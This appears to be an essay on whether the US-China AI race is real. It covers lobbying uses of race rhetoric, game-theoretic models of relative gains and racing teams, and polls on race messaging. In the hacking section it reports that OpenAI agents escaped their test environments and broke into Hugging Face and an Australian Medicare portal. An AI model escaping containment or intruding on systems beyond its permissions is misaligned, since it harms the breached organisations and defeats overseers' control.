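Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke describe something similar in AI. They argued in 2025 that many American policymakers believed China was racing to build artificial general intelligence, while most influential Chinese advisers doubted that such AI was close and the Chinese government concentrated on using AI in the economy. In Abiri's less reassuring account, Chinese leaders also treat AI as a contest for national survival. Even if Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke are right, Plous's model doesn't fully fit American leaders who want to be ahead in AI whatever China does,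 as some say they do. These leaders prefer being ahead to mutual restraint, so better information about China would not be enough to change their minds.

### Race talk as a sales pitch

A simpler explanation is that race talk helps people get what they want from the government. According to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch."

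Companies that sell to the military had a similar incentive. Transformer reports that Palantir and Scale AI urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China. Scale won a $249 million contract in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The Pentagon's annual budget request for AI more than doubled between 2021 and 2024, to $1.8 billion, though it might have grown without their urging.

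Other companies have used the race to argue against regulation. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models. According to the website, the bill would "let China take the lead on AI." Abiri calls this kind of reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice," the idea that a country must give up safety rules to win.

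AI companies have used the argument for many purposes. In March 2025, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic sent the Trump administration suggestions for its AI Action Plan. Google asked for federal law to override state laws on the most advanced models, and OpenAI wrote that state rules could undermine national security. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every proposal, including new data centres and fewer copyright restrictions on training data. Anthropic also urged the government to remove regulatory barriers to rapid deployment.

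Companies also draw opposite policy conclusions from the race, and these tend to suit their businesses. Nvidia, which would like to sell more chips to China, has said that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese laboratories that need those chips, wants tighter export controls. Both positions may be sincere, and there are respectable arguments for each. But if the race determined the right policy, more companies would probably support policies that cost them money.

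A motive for making a claim doesn't show that the claim is false, so China could be a serious rival even if everyone who said so stood to gain from saying it. These documents also don't show that talk of a race got companies what they asked for. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws after supporters of the ban warned that America would otherwise lose to China, but the ban never became law.

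The evidence about lobbying also comes from a small group of connected sources. Much of Transformer's article is based on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, and Abiri cites other work by him. Transformer discloses that its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also funded two of the organisations that helped shape President Biden's China policy. People who want stricter AI rules have an interest in presenting the race as an invention, just as companies do in presenting it as real.

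### Telling belief from tactics

People who sincerely believe in the race should act on that belief even when it loses them money. A chip company that thought a Chinese lead would be disastrous would support limits on its own exports, and a laboratory that thought so would accept expensive security rules to protect its models from theft. People who invoke the race only when it saves them money are more likely to be using it as a tactic. This test is imperfect because beliefs and financial interests can coincide. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the free world's survival depended on a huge expansion of computing and energy, then started a fund that invests in both. He may have done so for profit or because he believed his own argument.

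The timing of a leader's warnings can also help show whether they are sincere. Mark Zuckerberg jogged around Tiananmen Square in 2016 while courting the Chinese government. Two years later, when the Senate was considering how to regulate Facebook, he warned about Chinese competitors, and his notes for the hearing included the argument that breaking up the company would strengthen them. The shift looks tactical, but China had announced a plan in 2017 to become a world leader in AI by 2030, so someone with no stake in the matter could also have changed their mind. Private records would be more informative, especially if they showed leaders repeating the argument to people who could do nothing for them, or dismissing it among colleagues.

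The goal of the race has also changed. Under Biden, officials worried about who would build artificial general intelligence first. Under Trump, several senior advisers doubted that it was near, and David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, described winning as having the world run on American technology. Leaders kept talking of a race after its goal changed, so the idea may owe some of its popularity to the word itself. But the two administrations might also have sincerely agreed that China was a dangerous rival and disagreed only about which advantage mattered.

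The psychological explanation and the lobbying explanation can both be true, because a lobbying tactic works only if it appeals to somebody. Suppose a company tests two advertisements against a safety bill, and persuades 30 per cent of viewers by arguing that the bill would delay new medicines but 45 per cent by arguing that it would help China. The company will run the second advertisement, whatever its executives believe. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that it was an open secret in Washington that one could "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." Abiri also thinks that the Regulation Sacrifice persists partly because the public is ready to see competition everywhere.

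If that is right, leaders' speeches may be better evidence about their audiences than about the leaders themselves. Researchers could test whether leaders believe the race argument by watching what they do when it no longer appeals to audiences. Those who believed it would keep making it, while those who used it as a tactic would switch to another argument.

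## When it is reasonable to care about relative advantage in AI

Leaders who talk of a race for tactical reasons may still be right that there is one. Wanting to be ahead is a bias only if falling behind would do less harm than people fear. Judging how much harm it would do requires an argument about power, which psychology can't supply.

Amodei wants to slow down, so he isn't using this argument as an excuse for speed, though his company does gain from limits on its Chinese competitors. In the central passage of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which Bauschard quotes, Amodei warns that Chinese projects "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing." These are the risks that an AI system will pursue goals its developers did not intend. Even if the Chinese projects avoid these risks, Amodei adds, they will be able to dominate democracies militarily, for example with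 AI-driven drones.

The full argument needs five premises:

1. Better AI gives a country more military or economic power.
2. A lead can become large enough, and last long enough, for the leader to coerce others.
3. China would use such a lead against the United States and its allies.
4. If the United States held back, China would take the lead.
5. The country that wins can keep control of its own AI.

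If each of the five premises had an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five were true would be about a third. That would still be a good reason to worry, since people insure their houses against much less likely disasters, but it would not justify taking every possible risk to stay ahead.

### From better models to more power

Leopold Aschenbrenner gave an ambitious version of the first premise in *The free world must prevail*, part of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*. He predicted hacking that could cripple much of an enemy's military, swarms of autonomous drones and new weapons of mass destruction. He also thought it plausible that automated labour would raise economic growth to tens of per cent a year, so that within a decade the leading countries' economies would be far larger than everyone else's.

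The evidence is strongest for hacking. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and got into a non-public Medicare statistics portal in Australia. OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations of such activity. A government that ordered similar agents to attack could presumably do more damage.

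Bauschard objects that a high benchmark score isn't enough to produce drones, because people still have to find the minerals, make the parts, train the engineers and move the equipment to where the fighting is. If the United States had the model that solved the hardest mathematics problem while China had AI running in more factories, vehicles and hospitals, it would be unclear which was leading. This is a strong objection to claims about drones and economic growth, at least until AI can do most of the factory work. It matters less for cyberattacks, which need little more than computers.

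### How long a lead would last

Bauschard also points out that an American company might release the best model in September and a Chinese company a better one in October. Parrack estimates that the American lead in research is only a few months, and warns that China could erase much or all of it overnight by stealing models or copying secrets.

A lead of a few months could still matter if AI greatly speeds up AI research, which Amodei says has begun. Suppose one country is three months ahead and research then becomes ten times faster. Its three-month lead would then cover as much progress as two and a half years of research did before. The rival would reach the same point three months later, so the leader would have to do something decisive in the meantime. Against a country with nuclear weapons, that would probably mean finding a way to disable or intercept them. Aschenbrenner expected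 AI to make impenetrable missile defences possible, but this is speculation.

Parrack thinks the more durable American advantage is in computing power, where the United States leads China by about nine to one. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese one, but Parrack estimates that this would make its research only about 1.9 times as fast, because researchers can't do everything in parallel. The rest of the advantage comes from using AI rather than developing it. If the United States has nine units of computing power and China has one, and each spends half a unit on research, the United States has 17 times as much left to run AI in its economy and armed forces.

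On these figures, a large and lasting lead is currently more plausible for the United States than for China, though a Chinese lead is the one Americans fear. Even if a Chinese company had the best model, China would have far fewer chips to run it on. The American advantage could shrink if export controls fail, and it could matter less if China pools its computing power in a single project while American companies keep theirs separate.

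### What China would do with a lead

Bessent said in September that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away on AI, according to ChinaTechNews' *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026). His concern doesn't depend on China having a plan for world conquest, because it would be bad enough for the United States if China used its lead to dictate terms over trade or Taiwan.

In *China Derangement Syndrome*, Panickssery doubts that the Chinese government wants to dominate the world, but mentions the counterargument that countries tend to become aggressive once they are rich and strong, even if they were passive before. A reader of the essay thought that a China with a monopoly on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would obviously take over the world if it could do so while giving up almost nothing.

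This reasoning hardly depends on anything particular to China. If it is sound, the Chinese government has just as much reason to fear an American lead. Shultz (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* that the United States is the only country now relying on AI for military dominance.

China's record at home is weaker evidence of a threat to other countries than it may seem. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* notes that Amodei has conceded that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of their government's AI-enabled repression. A government that spies on its citizens won't necessarily attack other countries, though the spying does show little concern for the rights of people in its power.

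Other critics, such as Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke, doubt that China is racing to build artificial general intelligence at all. If they are right, China is less likely to gain a decisive lead soon. But we can infer little from this about what China would do with one, and a government can change its goal once it sees what the technology can do.

### What a slowdown would cost

Zuckerberg wrote in August that slowing American releases "even by a month" could add significant risk to American leadership. Amodei thinks American companies can slow down by as much as their lead without falling behind, and wants to widen that lead with tighter export controls, action against chip smuggling and better security at AI companies. He believes these measures would widen it significantly over the next three to five years, according to *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*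 (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

Geoffrey Douglas doubts that this plan would work. He argues in The Patriot Post's *AI* (2026) that smugglers will still get chips through, that Chinese companies can rent computing power abroad and that China can steal the models. He also thinks the plan requires the United States to hold back before it can know whether China will do the same.

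However, slowing down may delay progress less than it seems. Parrack points out that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. A steadier pace might have avoided some of these delays, and would also give laboratories time to protect their models from theft. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete demands of safety advocates would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2 per cent. *America First* asks whether the United States could slow down alone, on the grounds that no other country can produce a frontier model.

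Much depends on how long the slowdown would be. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the risks very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead. He wants the United States to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China still seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts that a treaty would cost money and have strategic disadvantages, but argues that racing would be riskier.

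The claim that slowing down would give China the lead is therefore weak if the slowdown lasts a few months, but strong if the United States slows down for several years without an agreement. Opponents of any slowdown often treat these as the same proposal.

### Who controls the winner's AI

A lead in AI is worth having only if the leader controls the AI. Bauschard finds that Amodei's essay contradicts itself on this point. Amodei warns in his discussion of safety that AI could escape human control, but when discussing China he assumes that the same systems will obey the government that owns them.

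Amodei could reply that he is comparing an American victory with a Chinese one. If American companies are more careful than Chinese ones, an American victory would be safer, though not entirely safe. He argues that one or two extra years of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk, because today's models, unlike those of 2023, are good subjects for research. In *Part 2* he writes that the right choices can make the risks very small.

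Lifland doesn't think anyone is a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. Shultz finds no evidence that Chinese developers are unconcerned about alignment, and thinks OpenAI's recent incidents show that American companies are not "carefully preventing" the risks. The incidents show that at least one leading American company has failed to control its agents, but not whether a Chinese company in the same position would have done better.

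The premises about a decisive lead and about control are also in tension. A few months' lead is most likely to be decisive if AI improves itself very quickly, but that is also when AI would be hardest to control. Anyone confident that AI will remain controllable because progress will be gradual has less reason to fear a brief Chinese lead.

### When countries should care about relative gains

Political scientists had a similar argument towards the end of the Cold War about whether countries that could all gain from cooperating would refuse to because others might gain more. Joseph Grieco argued in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988) that they often would. No world government protects countries from one another, so each must worry that today's partner will be tomorrow's enemy. He wrote a country's utility as

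*U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*)

where *V* is its own payoff, *W* is its partner's and *k* is its sensitivity to the gap. Grieco expected *k* to be higher towards an old adversary than an old ally. In the earlier example, outcome A (80 for one's own country and 90 for its rival) is worth 80 − 10*k* and outcome B (60 and 30) is worth 60 + 30*k*, so a country prefers B if *k* is above one half. The formula is equivalent to a degree of positionality of *k*/(1 + *k*), but Grieco's countries want to be ahead for the sake of survival, not for its own sake.

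Duncan Snidal replied in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) that the problem shrinks quickly when there are more than two countries. Suppose an agreement gives one country 5 and its partner 8, while a third country gets nothing. The first country falls 3 behind its partner but gains 5 on the outsider. Refusing the agreement would be risky, since the other two might make one without it. His argument is less reassuring for AI, because the United States and China are far ahead of everybody else.

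In *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991), Robert Powell models countries that care only about their own payoffs. They interact twice, and a country that gains more the first time may be able to use its advantage to attack the second time. If attacking would do the attacker little harm, countries turn down agreements that would help both of them. If it would do the attacker great harm, they accept unequal gains, because their partners can't use the difference against them.

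For example, suppose an agreement gives the United States 10 and China 20, and China might later use its advantage to extract 15 from the United States. The agreement is worth 10 − 15*p* to the United States, where *p* is the probability that China does so. Even a government with no wish to be ahead should refuse if *p* is above two thirds. But if China would lose more from coercion than the 15 it could extract, *p* should be close to zero, and the United States should accept.

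Powell's model suggests that concern for relative gains should depend on how AI is used. The United States loses nothing if China gains more from an AI-designed cancer drug, unless the extra wealth pays for weapons. But it could lose a lot if China gains more from AI that can shut down power grids. Nuclear weapons make it dangerous for either country to coerce the other, so an AI system that could neutralise them would be especially worrying.

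Some cooperation also creates no advantage to exploit. Two months after saying that nothing else would matter if China pulled away, Bessent described plans for a dialogue on superintelligence in ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The two governments would warn each other of serious incidents and compare methods for testing models before release. These plans are consistent with his fear of a Chinese lead, because a warning about an escaped AI system gives neither side much of an advantage. According to Douglas, Amodei similarly wants agreements on AI to be either highly verifiable or so narrow that cheating wouldn't be catastrophic.

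### The security dilemma

Suppose the United States wants a lead only to protect itself. China can't be sure of this, so it sees a danger and speeds up its own work, which makes the United States feel less safe. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. Robert Jervis explained in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that it is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when countries can't tell offensive weapons from defensive ones.

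AI does badly on the second count, because a model that finds weaknesses in software can help to repair or exploit them. Douglas argues against comparing AI agreements with nuclear arms control for this reason, since peaceful and military uses can run on the same system. This overlap is also a reason to doubt that one country can build a large lead without alarming the other.

The Chinese reaction to Amodei's essay shows some of this alarm. The foreign ministry called his warning "fearmongering" (Associated Press, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, 2026), and an analyst told the Global Times that such claims risked turning AI safety into a zero-sum issue. Since a government or state newspaper would probably object to calls for export controls anyway, a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, is more revealing. In Zhang's translation in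 *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (2026), Liu writes that he has "no choice but to join the cruel arms race." He meant competition among companies, which would build the models that threaten his job whether or not he helped. But he also distrusts an American lead, much as Amodei distrusts a Chinese one. He says he doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share the best AI with everyone, and he especially doesn't want Anthropic to control it.

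A lead could provoke the attack it was meant to prevent. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that if China's leaders believed American companies were close to artificial general intelligence, they might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American projects before it was too late. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* argues more generally that an attempt to win can look worthwhile on its own but be a bad decision once rivals' reactions are taken into account.

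A country can take the security dilemma seriously and still pay attention to its rivals. If China would race at the same speed whatever the United States did, American restraint wouldn't slow China down. But because of the dilemma, a good case for racing has to include an estimate of how China will respond, which "whoever wins AI wins" leaves out.

### A model of racing teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a mathematical model of how competition affects safety when several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

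A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins. If *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman looked for the equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own level of safety. If no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, each of the *n* teams chooses a safety level of *μ*/(*ne*), where *e* is enmity, or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. When *μ* is 2, two teams with total enmity choose a safety level of 2/(2 × 1), or 1, and there is no disaster. With five teams it falls to 0.4, so there is a 60 per cent chance of disaster. If those five teams had an enmity of only one half, safety would rise to 0.8.

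Information about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. For the two teams with total enmity, the chance that the winner's AI is safe falls from 100 per cent to 67 per cent when each team learns its own capability, because a team that knows it is weak cuts safety to compete. If both teams' capabilities are public, the chance is 58 per cent, because a leader that is only slightly ahead knows it could lose by being too cautious. The model leaves out what teams could learn from each other about safety, so it isn't a reason for the United States and China to stop telling each other about accidents.

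When capabilities are public, the leader can choose a safety level up to its lead divided by *e*. Above that level, the runner-up would rather cut safety and overtake it. For a lead of 0.3, the limit is 0.3 if *e* is 1 and 0.6 if *e* is one half. This resembles Amodei's claim that American companies can slow down by as much as their lead. But the relevant *e* is the runner-up's, so the United States could be more cautious if China had less to fear from an American victory. Amodei's proposals would lengthen the lead, but they might also increase this fear.

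### Is it worth rushing?

A simpler example shows how much enmity it takes to justify a risk. Suppose two teams are equally capable. If both are careful, each has a 0.5 chance of winning, and whichever wins has a safe AI with probability 0.9. For either team, this is worth

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9 × (1 − *e*) = 0.9 − 0.45*e*.

If one team rushes, its chance of winning rises to 0.7, but its AI is then safe with probability only 0.7. The rival wins the other 0.3 of the time and is still safe with probability 0.9. Rushing is worth

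0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9 × (1 − *e*) = 0.76 − 0.27*e*.

Rushing is therefore worthwhile for the team only if 0.18*e* is more than 0.14, so *e* has to be above about 0.78. The team must think a rival's safe victory is nearly as bad as a disaster. Rushing raises the overall chance of disaster from 10 to 24 per cent.

The answer changes if the rival is going to rush anyway. Suppose that two rushing teams again have equal chances of winning.

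| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Own team is careful | 0.9 − 0.45*e* | 0.76 − 0.49*e* |
| Own team rushes | 0.76 − 0.27*e* | 0.7 − 0.35*e* |

A team whose rival rushes does better by rushing too if *e* is above about 0.43. A team with an *e* of 0.6 should therefore be careful if its rival is careful and rush if its rival rushes. Two such teams would both prefer being careful together, which gives each 0.63, to rushing together, which gives each 0.49. They could still both rush because each misreads the other's intentions.

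A calm strategic judgement, without any hatred, can produce a high value of enmity, *e*. Suppose an American thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a victorious China would coerce the United States, and that coercion would destroy 80 per cent of the value of a safe outcome. Their *e* is 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4, so they should be careful even if China rushes. If they became certain that a victorious China would coerce the United States, their *e* would be 0.8 and they should rush even if China is careful. The increase would come entirely from their beliefs about China, not from a stronger desire to be ahead.

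The safety of a rushed system matters at least as much. If it were 0.6 instead of 0.7, rushing against a careful rival would be worth 0.69 − 0.27*e*, which for every *e* from 0 to 1 is less than the value of being careful. Someone who learned this and still wanted to rush would need a reason to think the rival was rushing too.

The numbers in this example are invented, and real competition doesn't end when someone wins. The example still shows that "China would misuse a lead" isn't enough to justify rushing. The case for rushing also depends on how much speed improves the chance of winning, how much it reduces safety and what China will do.

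### Telling judgement from bias

The best test of why a person cares about the lead is whether their concern changes when a premise of the strategic argument does. Someone who wants to be ahead for strategic reasons should care much less if they come to believe that China couldn't use the lead to coerce anyone. Someone with a positional preference would still want to be ahead, and someone with a zero-sum belief would still count China's gains as American losses.

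One could change a premise by asking people how they would feel if the leading country were Canada, which is unlikely to coerce the United States, or if China led only in medical AI. One could also ask whether they would accept equal progress if inspectors could reliably detect cheating, or whether they would slow down if the chance of losing control of AI doubled. A strategist's answers should shift in a predictable direction each time, but they may shift only partly, because it can be sensible to keep some lead as insurance against being wrong about China or the inspectors.

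Amodei does fairly well on this test, at least in his writing. He ties the acceptable slowdown to the size of the lead, would accept agreements that are verifiable or narrow, and writes in *Part 2* that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that safe AI was impossible. Bessent's support for an incident channel suggests that he doesn't treat every form of cooperation as a loss. Trump is harder to judge, because he accepted the same channel but rejected joint governance because he wanted to protect American companies' lead in products. That lead matters for security only if it brings some power to coerce.

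People can also make a wish to be ahead look reasonable by changing their reasons for it. Someone who first says that China will build superintelligence, then that it will dominate drones, and then that it will sell more software may be doing this. But each new argument could still be correct, so changing reasons is grounds for suspicion, not proof.

The same test applies to critics of the race. If China had nine times as much computing power as the United States, instead of the reverse, a Chinese lead would be more likely to last and an American slowdown would be riskier. A critic who would oppose racing just as strongly in that case may have other reasons, such as believing that nobody can control the technology, or may simply dislike rivalry.

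## Whether race arguments change public opinion on AI

Politicians and companies that warn of losing the AI race to China presumably expect the warning to change minds, but few researchers have run experiments to test whether it does. There are many polls, though their results depend a good deal on how the question is worded, especially on whether it says that staying ahead would mean giving something up.

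### Three messages about an arms race

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran the best-known experiment in 2018, years before most Americans had used an AI chatbot, as part of a survey of 2,000 American adults. The results appear in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a January 2019 report from the Center for the Governance of AI.

Everyone first read that, according to leading analysts, an "AI arms race" was beginning, with the United States and China spending billions of dollars on systems for surveillance, autonomous weapons and cyber operations. About a quarter of the participants, chosen at random, read nothing more. Each of the others read one of three additional texts:

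- **Stay ahead of China.** Some military and technology leaders wanted the government to invest much more so that American AI would stay ahead. A leaked memo by a National Security Council official described China as on "a path to getting there first."
- **Risk of war.** Racing countries might deploy military AI that they could not understand or control, which could lead to catastrophic accidents. Elon Musk thought competition over AI was the most likely cause of a third world war.
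- **Common humanity.** This text had the same paragraph about catastrophic accidents, followed by the physicist Stephen Hawking's view that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation but that researchers could also "create AI for the good of the world."

Participants then rated their agreement with two policies. One was to invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was to work hard to cooperate with China, even if the United States had to give up some of its advantages. The answers are in the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix B*.

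| Additional text | Agree with investing | Disagree with investing | Agree with cooperating | Disagree with cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 14% | 49% | 16% |
| Stay ahead of China | 48% | 17% | 46% | 19% |
| Risk of war | 46% | 20% | 50% | 16% |
| Common humanity | 50% | 13% | 51% | 15% |

The remaining participants were neutral or didn't know. The message about staying ahead of China had no clear effect on either answer, and support for investing was, if anything, slightly lower among people who read it. The war-risk message lowered support for investing, which was the only statistically significant effect.

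Zhang and Dafoe reported this fall as 27 per cent, but that figure refers to the average score on a scale from −2 ("strongly disagree") to 2 ("strongly agree"). The share of people who agreed with investing fell by only three percentage points. People who answered "don't know" were given the overall average score (Center for the Governance of AI, 2019). The average was about 0.61 without an additional text and 0.45 after the war-risk text, a difference of 0.17 points, or 27 per cent of 0.61. This is a small effect of roughly 0.15 standard deviations.

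The result could also be due to chance. Three messages and two questions make six comparisons. Even if no message had any effect, there would be roughly a one in four chance that at least one comparison would be statistically significant at the usual threshold. The common-humanity text adds to the doubt, because it contained the same warning about accidents but made no difference. Perhaps Musk's remark about a world war persuaded people, or Hawking's more hopeful ending reassured them.

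### Why the message about China may have failed

Everyone in the experiment encountered the race framing. Even people who read no additional text had just learned that an arms race with China was under way, and the question about investing reminded them that the United States might fall behind. Anyone inclined to respond to the idea of a race had probably done so already. The result therefore suggests that arguments for staying ahead add little once people have heard about the race, but it does not show that hearing about the race has no effect.

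Answers to the two policy questions were almost unrelated. The Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C* gives a correlation of −0.05 overall, and of −0.12 among people who had read the war-risk text. If most Americans had thought of rivalry and cooperation as alternatives, those who wanted to invest should have been clearly less willing to cooperate. (The main text reports that only 29 per cent of those who wanted to cooperate also wanted to invest, which is hard to reconcile with such a weak correlation. If the two answers were unrelated, the share would be nearly half.)

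A correlation near zero can also hide some opposition between support for the two policies. Some people tend to agree with any survey statement, and they would have agreed with both policies. That pushes the correlation up, and could have cancelled out a negative one among people who gave the questions more thought.

### Asking the same people twice

A poll by America's New Majority Project, which sorts voters into a "New Majority" and a "Left Minority", seems to show a much larger effect. At first, 19 per cent of Americans preferred policies allowing rapid AI development and 66 per cent preferred policies limiting it. After considering the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, 33 per cent preferred rapid development, a rise of 14 percentage points, while half still preferred limits.

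This is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment, because everyone heard about China, leaving no comparison group. People who are asked the same question twice may assume that the pollster expects them to reconsider. If another group had answered twice with nothing about China in between, and its support for rapid development had risen by 5 points, the effect of mentioning China would be 9 points, not 14. Asking twice could also make the effect look smaller than it is, since some people stick to their first answer to seem consistent.

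The questions also mentioned only one kind of danger. Describing AI systems escaping human control before repeating the question might have moved opinion in the opposite direction. In a campaign, people would hear both arguments, so a shift produced by hearing only one during a survey might not last.

Still, the poll and the 2018 experiment are compatible. The poll's first question was about AI development in the United States, so China may have been a new consideration for many respondents. In the experiment, everyone had read about China from the start. Mentioning the rivalry may therefore change some people's minds the first time and do little after that. If so, race arguments should have less effect now, because Americans have heard so many of them.

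### Experiments since 2025

Newer experiments on AI race messages are hard to find. The closest recent studies cover other arguments about AI or the rules people want for it.

*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports an experiment in which a representative sample of 2,142 Americans saw positive or negative messages about AI's effects on the environment. The positive messages lowered support for regulating AI and raised support for subsidising its adoption. So a short text can change what people want the government to do about AI, at least immediately afterwards. Messages about China may change fewer minds, since more people are likely to have settled views on China than on the environment.

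For *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lundgren and Tallberg ran a larger experiment in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. They used a conjoint design, in which people see pairs of proposals with randomly varied features and choose one from each pair. Each proposal aimed at either innovation or safety, left control to either governments or companies, and applied either nationally or internationally. Because the features varied at random, they could estimate each feature's effect by comparing how often people chose proposals with and without it.

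Across all seven countries, people chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation. Since each choice was between two proposals, this means they chose about 56 per cent of the safety proposals and 44 per cent of the innovation proposals. The other two features mattered only about a quarter as much. The preference for safety was similar whether the proposals concerned the workplace, policing or warfare.

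The results show that the public starts with a moderate preference for safety, which a race argument would have to overcome. The preference was weaker among people with high incomes, high levels of education and professional or managerial jobs, a group that includes most politicians and executives. None of the proposals mentioned a rival, so the results don't show how people would choose if safety meant falling behind one.

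### How many Americans want to lead?

Polls seem to conflict on how much Americans care about leading in AI. In June, Pew Research Center asked 3,488 adults how important it was for the United States to be "the world's leader" in developing AI (*What Americans think about the global AI race*, 2026). Forty-three per cent said it was "extremely" or "very" important, 34 per cent said "somewhat" and 22 per cent said "not too" or "not at all."

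In spring 2025, the think tank RAND asked 2,000 Americans nearly the same question, on a scale from 0 ("unimportant") to 10 ("critical to U.S. national interest"). Its report, *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), concludes from the 72 per cent who answered 6 or higher that the public shares the White House's view that AI is a contest America must win.

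Most of the difference between RAND's 72 per cent and Pew's 43 per cent comes from which answers each organisation counted. The 9s and 10s in RAND's data make up about 45 per cent, close to Pew's figure. Adding Pew's "somewhat important" answers to the stronger ones brings its share to 77 per cent, close to RAND's. The two surveys therefore found much the same thing, that a large minority cares a great deal about leading and another large group, including people who gave RAND a 6 out of 10, cares a little.

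Both organisations asked about leadership on its own, which makes it easy to call important. The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC instead asked 2,140 adults in late September 2026 to rate several goals for the government's approach to AI. Far more people gave high importance to human control of AI than to competing with China. According to Fortune, protecting workers rated about as high as human control, most people also rated economic growth and limiting environmental harm highly, and about half did so for innovation. Competing with countries like China came last of these six goals.

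Respondents could call every goal important, so they didn't have to rate competition low in order to rate other goals high. But the poll doesn't show which goal they would choose if two conflicted. A science teacher in Utah told the Associated Press that she objected to the reasoning that "they're doing it, so we have to do it." Someone else who gave both goals the same ratings as she did might accept that reasoning.

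### When safety has a price

Several pollsters have asked directly, or almost directly, about the conflict between developing AI carefully and developing it quickly. In a December 2025 poll, Fox News asked registered voters to choose between developing AI carefully to manage potential risks to the United States and developing it rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose careful development, as Balara (2025) reported in *Voters say go slow on AI development*.

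The result shows that caution sounds better to most people than speed, even when the option for speed mentions China. But each option came with a benefit and no cost, so a voter could choose careful development while assuming that America would stay ahead anyway. The result therefore doesn't show how many of the people who chose caution would accept a Chinese lead.

In a Change Research poll of 2,702 registered voters between 3 and 7 April 2026, a majority preferred stricter rules for AI even if the United States might lose its lead to China. More Republicans supported than opposed regulation on those terms, though they were less keen on it than Democrats and independents. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) compares this result with the firm's March 2025 survey. Most voters in that survey also preferred strict rules, even if American companies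 became somewhat less competitive, but a majority also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's progress.

In a Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults in September 2026, 63 per cent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce that risk (Goddard 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*). Other questions in Politico's polling that month did not mention falling behind. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore 2026) reports that 48 per cent agreed that AI was now advanced enough to justify pausing its development outright.

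Support for precautions is highest when nobody mentions a rival. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 86 per cent of American adults supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Given four options for the pace of development, 47 per cent wanted companies to slow down and 30 per cent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

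| Poll | What people weighed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Safety standards, even if they slow AI development | 86% for, 9% against |
| Balara (Fox News), December 2025 | Careful development to manage risks, or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |
| Swartz (Change Research), April 2026 | Stricter rules, even if the United States might lose its lead to China | Majority for stricter rules |
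| America's New Majority Project | Limits or rapid development, after considering a Chinese lead | 50% limits, 33% rapid |
| Goddard (Politico), September 2026 | Slowing down and potentially falling behind, to reduce the risk from AI | Split |

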